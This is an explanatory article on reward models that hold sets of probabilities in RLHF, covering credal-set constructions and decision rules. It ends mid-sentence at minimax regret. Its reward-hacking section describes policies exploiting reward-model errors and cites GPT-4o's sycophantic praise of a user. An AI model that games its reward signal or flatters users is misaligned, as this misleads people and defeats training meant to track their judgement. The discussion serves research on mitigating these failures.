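# Decision rules for a reward model that holds a set of probabilities rather than one

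## What does it mean for a reward model to hold a set of probabilities?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It has two learned parts, a reward model and a policy. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how much people would like the response. The policy, which is the system users eventually talk to, gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities towards responses that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring an objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of writing a reward function by hand.

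Most reward models give each response a single number, and the numbers for two responses imply a single probability that people prefer one to the other. The theory of imprecise probability, which philosophers and statisticians developed for cases where evidence is thin or conflicting, replaces that single probability with a set of them. A reward model could do the same. Understanding what the set would contain, and why it complicates training, requires some detail about the standard procedure.

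### From comparisons to a policy

The raw data are comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and links scores to choices by

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

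where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference enters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one score, and adjust the parameters to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset. A pair costs little when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and a lot when it trails.

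Training a policy simply to maximise r would push it towards whichever response scores highest, however strange that response is. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is most often the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a given prompt, the policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref), where KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

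Both sums run over all responses y. The KL term is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π assigns more probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. According to Lambert, most implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

The best policy has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Write Z for the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing each term of that sum by Z yields a proper probability distribution, and the objective rearranges to

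β log Z − β · KL(π, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimum is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.2, if one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7. If its reward is 1 higher, they are multiplied by about 148.

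### Reward hacking

That exponential also amplifies errors in the reward model. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward model by exploiting its errors, without being better by human judgement. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), this can happen when some bad response has a higher learned reward than the truly best response. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain bad response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 2 while every other response gets 0. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces the bad response 69% of the time. With β = 1, it does so less than 0.1% of the time, but such a heavy penalty also limits the improvements that the reward model gets right.

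Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, and an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as training proceeds, the reward model's score usually diverges from a stronger "gold" score that stands in for human judgement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that this happens especially when the reward model was trained on limited preference data. It would therefore be useful for a reward model to indicate where it has little evidence, which a single score cannot do.

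### Evenly split, or barely known

Suppose 1,000 people vote on one pair of responses and split 500 to 500, while ten people vote on another pair and split five to five. The best single estimate is 50% for both pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model that fits the votes gives both a score difference of zero. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can express disagreement among people only by shrinking that difference. The model cannot express ignorance at all. Yet a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 53% for the first pair and from 19% to 81% for the second. The first interval shows that people are about evenly split, while the second is wide mostly because we have little evidence, and more votes would probably narrow it.

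Real splits are common enough that this matters. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each of which went to two crowdworkers and two experts, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. (They answered on a five-point scale, so that figure is not the same as a 50% vote.)

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices that split 50/50 fit at least three different populations. Everyone might be choosing at random; half the people might firmly hold one view and half the other; or everyone might see a tie and toss a coin because the form demands an answer. More anonymous votes would measure the rate more precisely, but they could not separate these cases. Asking the same people twice identifies the firm split, because in that population two people picked at random disagree half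 the time, but nobody changes their own answer. Detecting hidden ties requires letting people abstain.

Machine-learning researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of knowledge removes. Philosophers make a related distinction between the weight of evidence (how much there is) and its balance (which way it points). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with coins. If a coin is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, the probability of heads is 0.5. If nothing is known about a coin's bias, a defender of sets of probabilities would answer with the entire range from 0 to 1.

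A defender of single probabilities can reasonably reply that the two states of mind differ in how much new evidence would change the estimate. One more toss barely changes the estimate for the fair coin, but with a uniform prior over the unknown bias, a single head raises the other estimate from 50% to 67%. This records the difference but, as the Encyclopedia entry notes, doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the fair coin, since expected value depends only on the current estimates, which are equal. Likewise, a policy that maximises expected reward treats equal expected rewards the same, whether they are based on a thousand votes or ten.

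A wide range of probabilities can reflect disagreement as well as ignorance. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can justify a wide range even when there is plenty of evidence, and the philosopher Isaac Levi used sets of probabilities to represent groups whose members disagree. When a reward model gives a wide range, its users still have to find out what produced it.

### Credal sets

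Levi used the term "credal set" for a set of probability distributions that represents a state of belief. The Encyclopedia entry compares the set to a committee, where each distribution is one member's complete opinion and all the opinions are compatible with the evidence. The entry is about beliefs and bets, but its definitions also apply to language models if we treat a response as the bet and its reward as the payout.

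Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a secure job and open a café, and asks for an opinion. Response A goes through the plan's weak points. Response B is encouraging and mentions one risk. Of two candidate reward functions, r₁ is correct if people mainly want candour, and r₂ is correct if they mainly want encouragement. The evidence supports a probability of 0.3 for r₁ and supports 0.7 equally well, so the credal set has two members.

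| | Reward under r₁ | Reward under r₂ | Expected reward, P(r₁) = 0.3 | Expected reward, P(r₁) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Response B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The lower expectation of a response is its smallest expected reward across the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. These are 0.30 and 0.70 for A, and 0.39 and 0.51 for B. If the set has only one member, both equal the ordinary expected reward. Adding every value of P(r₁) between 0.3 and 0.7 to the set would not change any of the four values for A and B, because expected reward changes linearly between those endpoints.

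The pair of numbers is a summary that loses information. In the table, A does well exactly where B does badly. Someone who saw only the two ranges could not know that, and might imagine a member of the set under which both responses are at their best.

When new evidence arrives, the reward model updates each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule and drops any that gave the evidence probability zero. The updated distributions form the new set. Suppose one more person compares the two responses and picks A. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this has probability σ(0.7) = 0.67 if r₁ is right and σ(−0.6) = 0.35 if r₂ is right, so the vote multiplies the odds of r₁ by about 1.9 for both members. The member that gave r₁ probability 0.3 now gives it 0.45, and the member that gave it 0.7 now gives it 0.81. Ten independent votes for A in a row would put both above 0.99, so in this example the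 evidence brings the members together.

### A range, a set of distributions, an ensemble

Papers on uncertain reward models use several different objects. Three are easy to confuse, and each can be read as a different credal set.

A reward model can hold a range for the probability that people prefer response A to response B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, gets such ranges from reward models that output a lower and an upper bound on each response's score. The upper probability is σ(upper bound for A − lower bound for B), and the lower probability is σ(lower bound for A − upper bound for B). The corresponding credal set contains every distribution over the two outcomes "a person picks A" and "a person picks B" whose probability for A lies in that range. This is enough for betting on the next vote, but it provides little information about rewards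 in general. Bounding each score separately can also overstate the uncertainty. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0.5 under one reward function, and A scores 0.5 and B scores 0 under another. Both functions give a 62% probability that people prefer A, but the separate bounds give a range from 50% to 73%.

A set of distributions over reward functions holds more information. The café example uses this kind of set, which fits the definition of a credal set most directly. The set implies a range for every comparison. In the example, the member at 0.3 makes it 45% likely that a random person picks A, and the member at 0.7 makes it 57% likely. It would be a mistake to report this range as the earlier one, or the reverse, because the range from 30% to 70% is about which reward function is right and the range from 45% to 57% is about what the next person will choose.

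A single distribution over reward functions, however spread out, is a credal set with one member. Hahami and colleagues, for instance, argue for replacing the single score for each response with a distribution over possible rewards. This adds variance, but it is still one distribution, so each response has a single expected reward.

In practice, people mostly build an ensemble, a finite collection of reward models, which *RewardUQ* calls the predominant approach. In the simplest version, developers train the same reward model several times from different random starting points, sometimes on resampled data. Versions that need less compute share one language model and train only several small output layers on top of it. Each member is a reward function, not a probability distribution over reward functions, so someone has to decide how to interpret the collection.

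One option is to treat the members of an ensemble as equally likely guesses. The ensemble then represents a single distribution, and the expected reward of a response is the average of its scores. The alternative is to treat each member as a distribution that is certain of its own reward function. The ensemble is then a credal set with one distribution per member, and the lower expectation of a response is its lowest score. If r₁ and r₂ in the café example were the two members of an ensemble, averaging would give A 0.5 and B 0.45, so A would rank higher. The lower expectations would be 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so B would rank higher on that measure. The training of the two models doesn't determine which interpretation is correct.

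### Two members, two policies

The KL-penalised objective is linear in reward, so with a single distribution over reward functions, we can replace r(y) with its expected value and use the same closed-form solution as for a known reward. With a credal set, we can do this separately for each distribution in the set.

In the café example, suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β = 0.2. Under the member that gives r₁ a probability of 0.7, A's expected reward is 0.31 higher than B's, and the optimal policy answers with A 82% of the time. Under the member that gives r₁ a probability of 0.3, A's expected reward is 0.21 lower than B's, and the optimal policy answers with A 26% of the time. Each policy maximises expected reward minus the penalty under a distribution that the evidence permits, so maximising expected reward does not determine a single policy for the whole set.

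Some philosophers reject sets of probabilities because this kind of deadlock seems to leave a person unable to act. The Encyclopedia entry answers that one reason for using sets was that they can represent options as incomparable. That is a fair defence of sets as a description of belief, but a training run still has to produce one policy.

The members sometimes rank the responses the same way. A has the higher expected reward under any member that gives r₁ a probability above about 0.46. Two votes for A raise the lower member's probability for r₁ from 0.3 to 0.60, so A then has the higher expected reward under both members and the choice is easy again. But a policy also has to answer prompts that nobody has voted on, and the members may still rank the responses to those prompts differently.

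## Where does the set come from, and why not average it?

A reward model with a credal set needs a procedure for choosing which distributions belong in the set. Machine-learning researchers have built such procedures mostly for classifiers, which give probabilities to a fixed list of labels. A comparison between two responses is a classification with two labels, "a person picks A" and "a person picks B", so these procedures are easy to state for reward models too.

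### The range spanned by an ensemble

The simplest procedure starts from an ensemble. Suppose three reward models put the probability that people prefer A to B at 55%, 62% and 70%. The credal set consists of these three distributions and every mixture of them (their convex hull), so the probability that people prefer A ranges from 55% to 70%. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes little compute. As with expected rewards in the café example, the smallest and largest values always occur at members of the ensemble, so there is no need to search the mixtures.

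The width of that range is harder to interpret. If a developer trains a fourth model and it gives 48%, the range becomes 48% to 70%. An extra model can widen the range or leave it unchanged but never narrow it, so the range can grow without any new votes. In practice, the range is more likely to be too narrow than too wide. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, observe that the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to cluster around the best-fitting model, which leaves out many models that explain the data almost as well.

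### Every model that fits nearly as well

They define the set by how well each model fits the training labels. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to all the training labels together, and its relative likelihood is that probability divided by the best model's likelihood. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, the credal set contains the predictions of every model whose relative likelihood is at least α.

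They illustrate this with ten tosses of a fair coin, for which the best estimate of the probability of heads was 0.6. The true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of (0.5/0.6)⁶ · (0.5/0.4)⁴ = 0.82, so a set with α = 0.9 excludes the true value and a set with α = 0.8 includes it.

The construction also distinguishes the two pairs of responses from the previous section, where people split five to five and 500 to 500. With α = 0.15, the probability of A runs from 22% to 78% for the ten votes and from 47% to 53% for the thousand. These ranges are close to the 95% confidence intervals given there because a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks implies that, with one unknown quantity and plenty of data, α = 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence region. The match depends on regularity conditions and on the number of unknowns, so it gives little help in choosing α for a neural network with millions of parameters.

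Lowering α raises coverage, which is how often the set contains the true distribution. It also lowers efficiency, which Löhr and colleagues measure as one minus the average width of the probability ranges. They count one method as better than another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one.

Nobody can check every possible neural network, so they approximate the set in steps:

- Train one model as well as possible and treat it as the best.
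- Train further models, and stop each one when its relative likelihood reaches an assigned value. The values are evenly spaced from α upwards.
- Start each of these models almost certain of some label, with different models favouring different labels, by adding a large constant to one of its outputs.

Because of the last step, the set spans every distribution before training and shrinks as the models learn. The members of an ordinary ensemble all start close to uniform predictions, so they appear to agree before they have learned anything.

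Training many copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) need only one trained classifier. They add a constant to its score for one label on every input, and increase the constant until the likelihood of the training data falls to a fraction α of its original value. This gives the upper end of the label's probability range, and lowering the score in the same way gives the lower end. The method works for CLIP, a model that links images to text, for which they say earlier constructions were infeasible. It cannot be applied directly to reward models. If the two labels are "the first response wins" and "the second response wins", adding a constant to one label's score only changes how much the model favours whichever response comes first. A developer would have to choose other shifts, such as changes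 to the scores of certain kinds of response.

### Counting the evidence nearby

A model's fit to a whole dataset may reveal little about a particular input. A reward model could have been trained on thousands of comparisons about recipes and almost none about tax law. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) therefore bases plausibility on the training examples near the input. It measures nearness using a trained network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the network. Each training example gets a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between its embedding and the new input's grows.

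For each label k, the evidence eₖ(x) is the sum of the weights of the training examples with that label, and e(x) is the total over all labels. The local best estimate is the share p̂ₖ = eₖ(x)/e(x). Treating the weights as if they were counts of votes, the relative likelihood of another distribution p is

Λ(p) = Π (pₖ/p̂ₖ)^eₖ(x), and so log Λ(p) = −e(x) · KL(p̂, p).

KL is the same measure of difference between distributions that appears in the KL penalty. Requiring Λ(p) to be at least α gives

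KL(p̂, p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x).

The credal set is thus a ball around the local estimate, and its radius is inversely proportional to the amount of nearby evidence. With α = 0.15 and evenly split evidence, evidence worth 10 votes again gives a range of 22% to 78%, while 1,000 votes' worth gives 47% to 53% and half a vote's worth gives 0.01% to 99.99%.

This should make the sets wide for unfamiliar inputs. To test that, Löhr and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then mixed in images from other collections. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are fairly similar to CIFAR-10, while SVHN (house numbers) and Places365 (scenes) are less so. For each image, they computed the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The AUROC score is the probability that a random image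 from another collection has a larger gap than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Construction | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local evidence, Löhr and colleagues 2026 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Best of the six other credal methods | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Models stopped early, Löhr and colleagues 2025 | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
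| One shifted model, Hofman and colleagues | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |

The local method scores highest on every dataset, by one or two points. Its SVHN scores varied by about 0.005 between runs, so its lead of 0.008 on that dataset is the least certain. I think a second test is more informative than these small margins.

 

As the researchers corrupted images of blood cells more severely, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply and the local sets grew substantially. The sets from the other methods barely grew.

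These are all image classifiers, not reward models. The property would be valuable in a reward model, because a policy in training drifts towards responses unlike any that people compared. But the method is only as good as its embeddings, which Löhr and colleagues name as a limitation. If a network represents flattering answers and good answers similarly, a flattering answer will have plenty of evidence nearby and a narrow set. Löhr and colleagues also cite the objection that uncertainty about labels differs from whether an input comes from a new source, so a good AUROC score supports the sets only indirectly.

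### Sets that represent disagreement

The constructions so far treat the spread as ignorance. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) starts instead from labels on which people disagree. Its example of an imprecise label is "at least 70% probability of cat", which fits many distributions over cat, dog and the other classes. Merging the annotators' answers into one distribution discards these alternatives before training begins, and retraining the model many times on the merged labels cannot recover them.

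The set contains every probability distribution that gives the most popular label at least the share of annotators who chose it. A shared network feeds two outputs, one trained to minimise the worst loss that the set allows and the other to minimise the best. The predicted credal set consists of both outputs and all their mixtures.

This construction gives odd results for comparisons. The width of the set depends on how divided people are, but it does not depend on how many of them voted. If seven people out of ten pick A, the set for A runs from 70% to 100%, and 700 out of 1,000 gives the same set. An even split gives a range from 50% to 100% for whichever response a tie-breaking rule happens to select.

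Levi's approach avoids the lopsided ranges by using one distribution for each person or group. Suppose experienced programmers want terse answers and beginners want explanations. A set with one member for each group keeps both views, and it should stay wide however many votes come in, because the groups differ. A developer who mistakes that width for ignorance would pay for more comparisons and learn nothing from them.

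### The case for averaging

Given a set, we could attach a weight μ(p) to each member and average:

p*(X) = Σ μ(p) p(X).

Averaging the set gives an ordinary probability distribution. The classical theory of choice rests on axioms, including completeness, which requires that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), anyone whose preferences satisfy Leonard Savage's version of the axioms ranks options as if by expected utility under a unique probability function. A credal set gives no such ranking for the two responses in the café example, but weighting its members equally ranks A higher, just as averaging r₁ and r₂ did. With β = 0.2, the best policy then answers with A 56% of the time.

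Averaging also lets the weights shift toward members that predict well. If the next person in that example picks A, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the member with P(r₁) = 0.7 from 50% to 56%, because that member gave A the higher probability. Updating each member of a credal set separately involves no weights, so a member that keeps predicting badly stays in the set unless it gave probability zero to something that was observed. A single distribution also avoids problems that sets have over time. Its current probability for an event always equals the expected value of its probability after an observation, and free evidence never lowers the expected reward of choosing the best action.

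These advantages are large, so a developer needs a strong reason to give them up. The most obvious worry is where the weights come from. In the café example, averaging favours A only if the member with P(r₁) = 0.7 gets more than about 40% of the weight. Equal weights are a further assumption, even when the evidence supports both members equally well. Defenders of sets add that being undecided is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between A and B would choose A if its reward rose by 0.01 in every case. In the café example, that increase doesn't settle the choice, because one member still favours A and the other still favours B.

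### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example raises a problem for every choice of weights. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays 1 or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

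Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, choosing the bet whose odds they know in both cases. Maximising expected value under a single distribution cannot produce this pattern. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than blue. Preferring IV to III requires blue and yellow together to be more probable than red and yellow together, which makes blue more probable than red. Averaging a set of distributions gives a single distribution, so it cannot produce the pattern either, whatever the weights. A credal set that lets the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3 gives the lower expectations in the last column, and ranking the bets by these lower expectations reproduces both choices.

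The choices break one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two options must not depend on events in which they pay the same. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, and so do III and IV. Changing the yellow payoff from 0 to 1 should therefore make no difference, yet it reverses the preference. Anyone who finds the principle compelling will conclude that the people in the experiments are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities reports that the pattern is robust but far from universal, and that some experiments find it less often than the literature suggests.

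Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the dislike of bets with unknown odds without using sets of probabilities. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may know something or be able to tilt the odds, so people have learned to distrust such bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein did not have reward models in mind, but their explanation is relevant because a policy in training in effect picks the bets. Optimisation favours the responses that score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. Caution about poorly understood responses could therefore make sense even to someone who accepts all of Savage's axioms, provided their single distribution took this selection into account. Averaging an ensemble does not by itself account for it.

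### Averaging away independence

Another objection is that averaging can lose a feature that all the models share. Let X be "this user prefers candour" and Y be "this user prefers short answers". One reward model gives each a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat X and Y as independent. The probability of both together is 1/9 under the first model and 4/9 under the second, which averages to 5/18. But the averaged probabilities of X and Y are 1/2 each, so independence would require 1/4. Under either model alone, learning that the user likes short answers would not change the probability of candour, but under the average it raises that probability from 1/2 to 5/9.

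How bad this is depends on what the two models represent. Suppose exactly one of them is right and we don't know which. Learning that a user likes short answers is then evidence for the model that gave this preference a probability of 2/3. That model's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which justifiably raises the probability of candour to 5/9. But if the models represent the considered opinions of two groups, and neither will turn out to be the right one, averaging them creates a connection between short answers and candour that neither group believes in.

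A set avoids this objection only if it leaves out mixtures of the models. The convex hull of the two models contains their average, including the dependence that averaging introduces, and the Encyclopedia entry notes that Levi's insistence on convex sets conflicts with this argument for using sets. Adding mixtures does no harm if we only want the lower and upper expectations of a response, since these stay the same, but it matters if we want the set to preserve agreement about independence.

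### Why stop at sets?

If a single number is too precise, the edges of a set seem too precise as well. A range from 30% to 70% excludes 29.9%, and no evidence about what people like in an answer is precise enough to justify that cutoff. The same objection would apply to a set of sets or a probability distribution over sets. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that we should avoid this regress by using a single probability.

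The Encyclopedia entry replies pragmatically that a model of belief should be as complicated as its job requires. A calculation of the tides, for example, has to include the moon but can ignore Venus, and a calculation of a cannonball's path can ignore both. Sets of probabilities can represent suspended judgement and make sense of Ellsberg's choices, which is a reason to use them rather than a single probability. A more complicated model would be harder to use.

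An alternative to using the set alone is to put a distribution over its members, so that some count as more plausible than others. If decisions depend only on the average p*, however, this reduces to a single distribution and cannot produce Ellsberg's choices. If decisions use the weights in some other way, the theory departs from expected utility as much as one that uses sets.

The pragmatic reply is reasonable for beliefs, but a developer still has to choose the edges of the set, and that choice sometimes matters a lot. If the set in the café example ran from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of from 0.3 to 0.7, A would have the higher expected reward under every member, and there would be no conflict to resolve. Ideally, training would find the right edges from the data.

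### Can training reward an honest set?

Training can encourage honest reporting of single probabilities. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting the probability they believe. The usual loss for reward models, the negative log of the probability given to the response the person picked, has this property. If 60% of people prefer A, a model does best on average by giving A a probability of 60%.

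Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved a version of this result for credal sets. They call a score strictly proper if the honest report does at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set, and strictly better under at least one.

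Suppose a set P has several members, one of which is p. A forecaster who believes exactly p must expect a strictly better score from reporting p than from reporting P. A forecaster who believes P must expect, under every member including p, at least as good a score from reporting P as from reporting p. These requirements contradict each other, because both compare the same two reports under p. Singh and colleagues also show that if we drop the word "strictly", the only scores left are constant across all forecasts, so forecasters have no incentive to report anything in particular.

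Attempts to extend the usual loss show what goes wrong. Suppose the honest range for A is 30% to 70%.

- If we average the losses at the two ends, the range costs 0.78 whichever response wins, while a flat 50% costs 0.69. The rule rewards false precision.
- If we charge only the loss at the more favourable end, the range costs 0.36 and beats 50%, but a range from 0% to 100% costs nothing at all. The rule rewards saying nothing.

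Calibration checks have the second weakness too. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a series of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones, so a model that forecasts 0 to 1 for every event always passes.

Philosophers disagree about the lesson. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general theorem to argue that the popular view that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth is incompatible with another popular view, that rational beliefs can be imprecise. For reward models, the result means that a developer cannot expect the minimum of a single loss on individual votes to be the set that the evidence supports. The relative-likelihood methods instead train with the ordinary loss, and somebody chooses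 the α that determines the set's width. One can check that choice afterwards by measuring coverage, but this requires knowing the true split of opinion, and the four raters per comparison in MultiPref are far too few to establish it.

Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by adding a decision-maker who will act on the forecast. The decision-maker announces in advance that they will average the reported set with randomly drawn weights, take the best action under the resulting distribution, and pay the forecaster a share of the proceeds. Because the forecaster doesn't know the weights, they can't gain by replacing the set with a convenient single member. If every weighting is possible and each distribution has a unique best action, the honest set is the only optimal report. The forecaster therefore reports the set honestly because the decision-maker has promised to average it. Singh and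 colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work. Unlike their forecaster, a reward model in training has no belief to report apart from what its loss has produced.

The remaining option is to ask people how much imprecision they want. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, say they know of no existing operational method for this and propose one for classifiers that may answer with several labels instead of one. It estimates how much a user values a correct pair of labels, from half as much as a correct single label to just as much. In each question, the user sees a few examples on which a precise and a cautious classifier differ, chosen so that someone in the middle of the remaining range would find the two equally good. Each answer roughly halves the range. On six datasets, each question needed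 between 4 and 12 examples, but the user was simulated, with a fixed preference, and experiments with real people are still to come.

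## Which responses does each decision rule select?

When the members of a credal set rank the responses differently, a developer needs a rule for deciding which responses the policy may give. Decision theorists have proposed several. All the rules below amount to maximising expected reward when the set has a single member, but with a larger set they can select quite different responses. The rules were developed for bets and other decisions, not reward models, so here too a response stands in for a bet and its reward for the payout.

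Suppose people ask whether they can eat yoghurt a few days past its date. They want either a direct answer or a cautious one, and the evidence is consistent with any probability p from 0.3 to 0.8 that they want the direct one. The credal set has one member for each value of p. The policy has four possible responses. Direct is a simple yes, and Cautious explains the risks and how to check the pot. Mixed does a little of both and satisfies neither group very well. Flawed direct is Direct plus a clumsy sentence that lowers the score by one point for every reader.

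| Response | Reward if direct is wanted | Reward if caution is wanted | Expected reward | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 | 8 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 2 | 7 |
| Mixed | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Flawed direct | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 | 2 | 7 |

If we knew p, we would choose Direct when p is above 0.5 and Cautious when it is below. In the formulas that follow, E_P(f) is the expected reward of response f under member P, and L(f) and U(f) are the lower and upper expectations of f's reward.

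### Rules that reject responses

Interval dominance rejects a response if its upper expectation is below another response's lower expectation. So f survives if

U(f) ≥ L(g) for every alternative g.

All four responses survive, because none has an upper expectation below 4.5, the highest lower expectation in the table. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, cites a paper by Marco Zaffalon and colleagues on diagnosing dementia as background to this rule. The philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed a much stricter version, which accepts a response only if its lower expectation is at least as high as every alternative's upper expectation. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, objects that this version often accepts no response, and it accepts none in the yoghurt example.

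Maximality rejects a response only if some single alternative beats it under every member. So f survives if

there is no g with E_P(g) > E_P(f) for every P in the set.

Peter Walley defended this rule in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, using a term from Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The rule rejects Flawed direct, which is one point worse than Direct whatever p is. It keeps the other three because no single alternative beats any of them at every p. Mixed beats Direct only when p is below 0.45, and beats Cautious only when p is above 0.55.

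Interval dominance does not reject Flawed direct because it compares Direct at p = 0.3 with Flawed direct at p = 0.8, although p cannot have both values. Narrowing the set doesn't necessarily fix this. If p lay between 0.6 and 0.8, Direct would range from 6 to 8 and Flawed direct from 5 to 7. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance would still keep Flawed direct, although it would now reject Cautious and Mixed.

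Troffaes would remove Flawed direct before applying any of these rules, because it earns less than Direct in both possible cases. This screening is sensible, but it removes only the most obviously bad responses. If Flawed direct earned 10.1 when people want directness, it would pass, even though Direct would still have the higher expected reward at every p up to 0.8.

E-admissibility permits a response if it is best under at least one member. So f survives if

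there is a P in the set with E_P(f) ≥ E_P(g) for every alternative g.

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1952, and Isaac Levi named it and defended it most fully. The rule permits Direct, which is best when p is at least 0.5, and Cautious, which is best when p is at most 0.5. It rejects Mixed because, at every p, one of the other two has an expected reward of at least 5.

Bradley points out that the last two formulas differ mainly in the order of "for every alternative" and "there is a member". Maximality lets us defend Mixed against Direct with p = 0.4 and against Cautious with p = 0.6, while E-admissibility requires a single value of p that defends Mixed against both.

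### Rules that score responses

Each of the remaining rules scores the responses and picks the best, so it leaves more than one only when responses tie for best.

Gamma-maximin picks the response with the highest lower expectation, L(f). The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989, and *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) identifies it as the rule behind distributionally robust machine learning, which trains a model for the worst distribution in a set. In the example, it picks Mixed, whose lower expectation is 4.5, compared with 3 for Direct and 2 for the others. E-admissibility rejects Mixed because it is not best under any p.

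Gamma-maximax picks the response with the highest U(f), here Direct. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) describes it as considering only each alternative's maximum expected utility. This is dangerous for a policy trained on an imperfect reward model, because a single member of the set that badly overrates a response is enough to get it selected.

The Hurwicz rule is a compromise between the two. Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for choices where nothing is known about the probabilities, and Bradley adapts it to sets by scoring each response as

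α L(f) + (1 − α) U(f),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Direct scores 8 − 5α, Cautious and Flawed direct score 7 − 5α, and Mixed scores 4.5. Direct therefore wins while α is below 0.7, and Mixed wins above that. Nothing in the evidence about what people like determines α, so a developer would have to choose it separately.

Minimax regret measures how much reward a response could lose compared with the best one. Its score is

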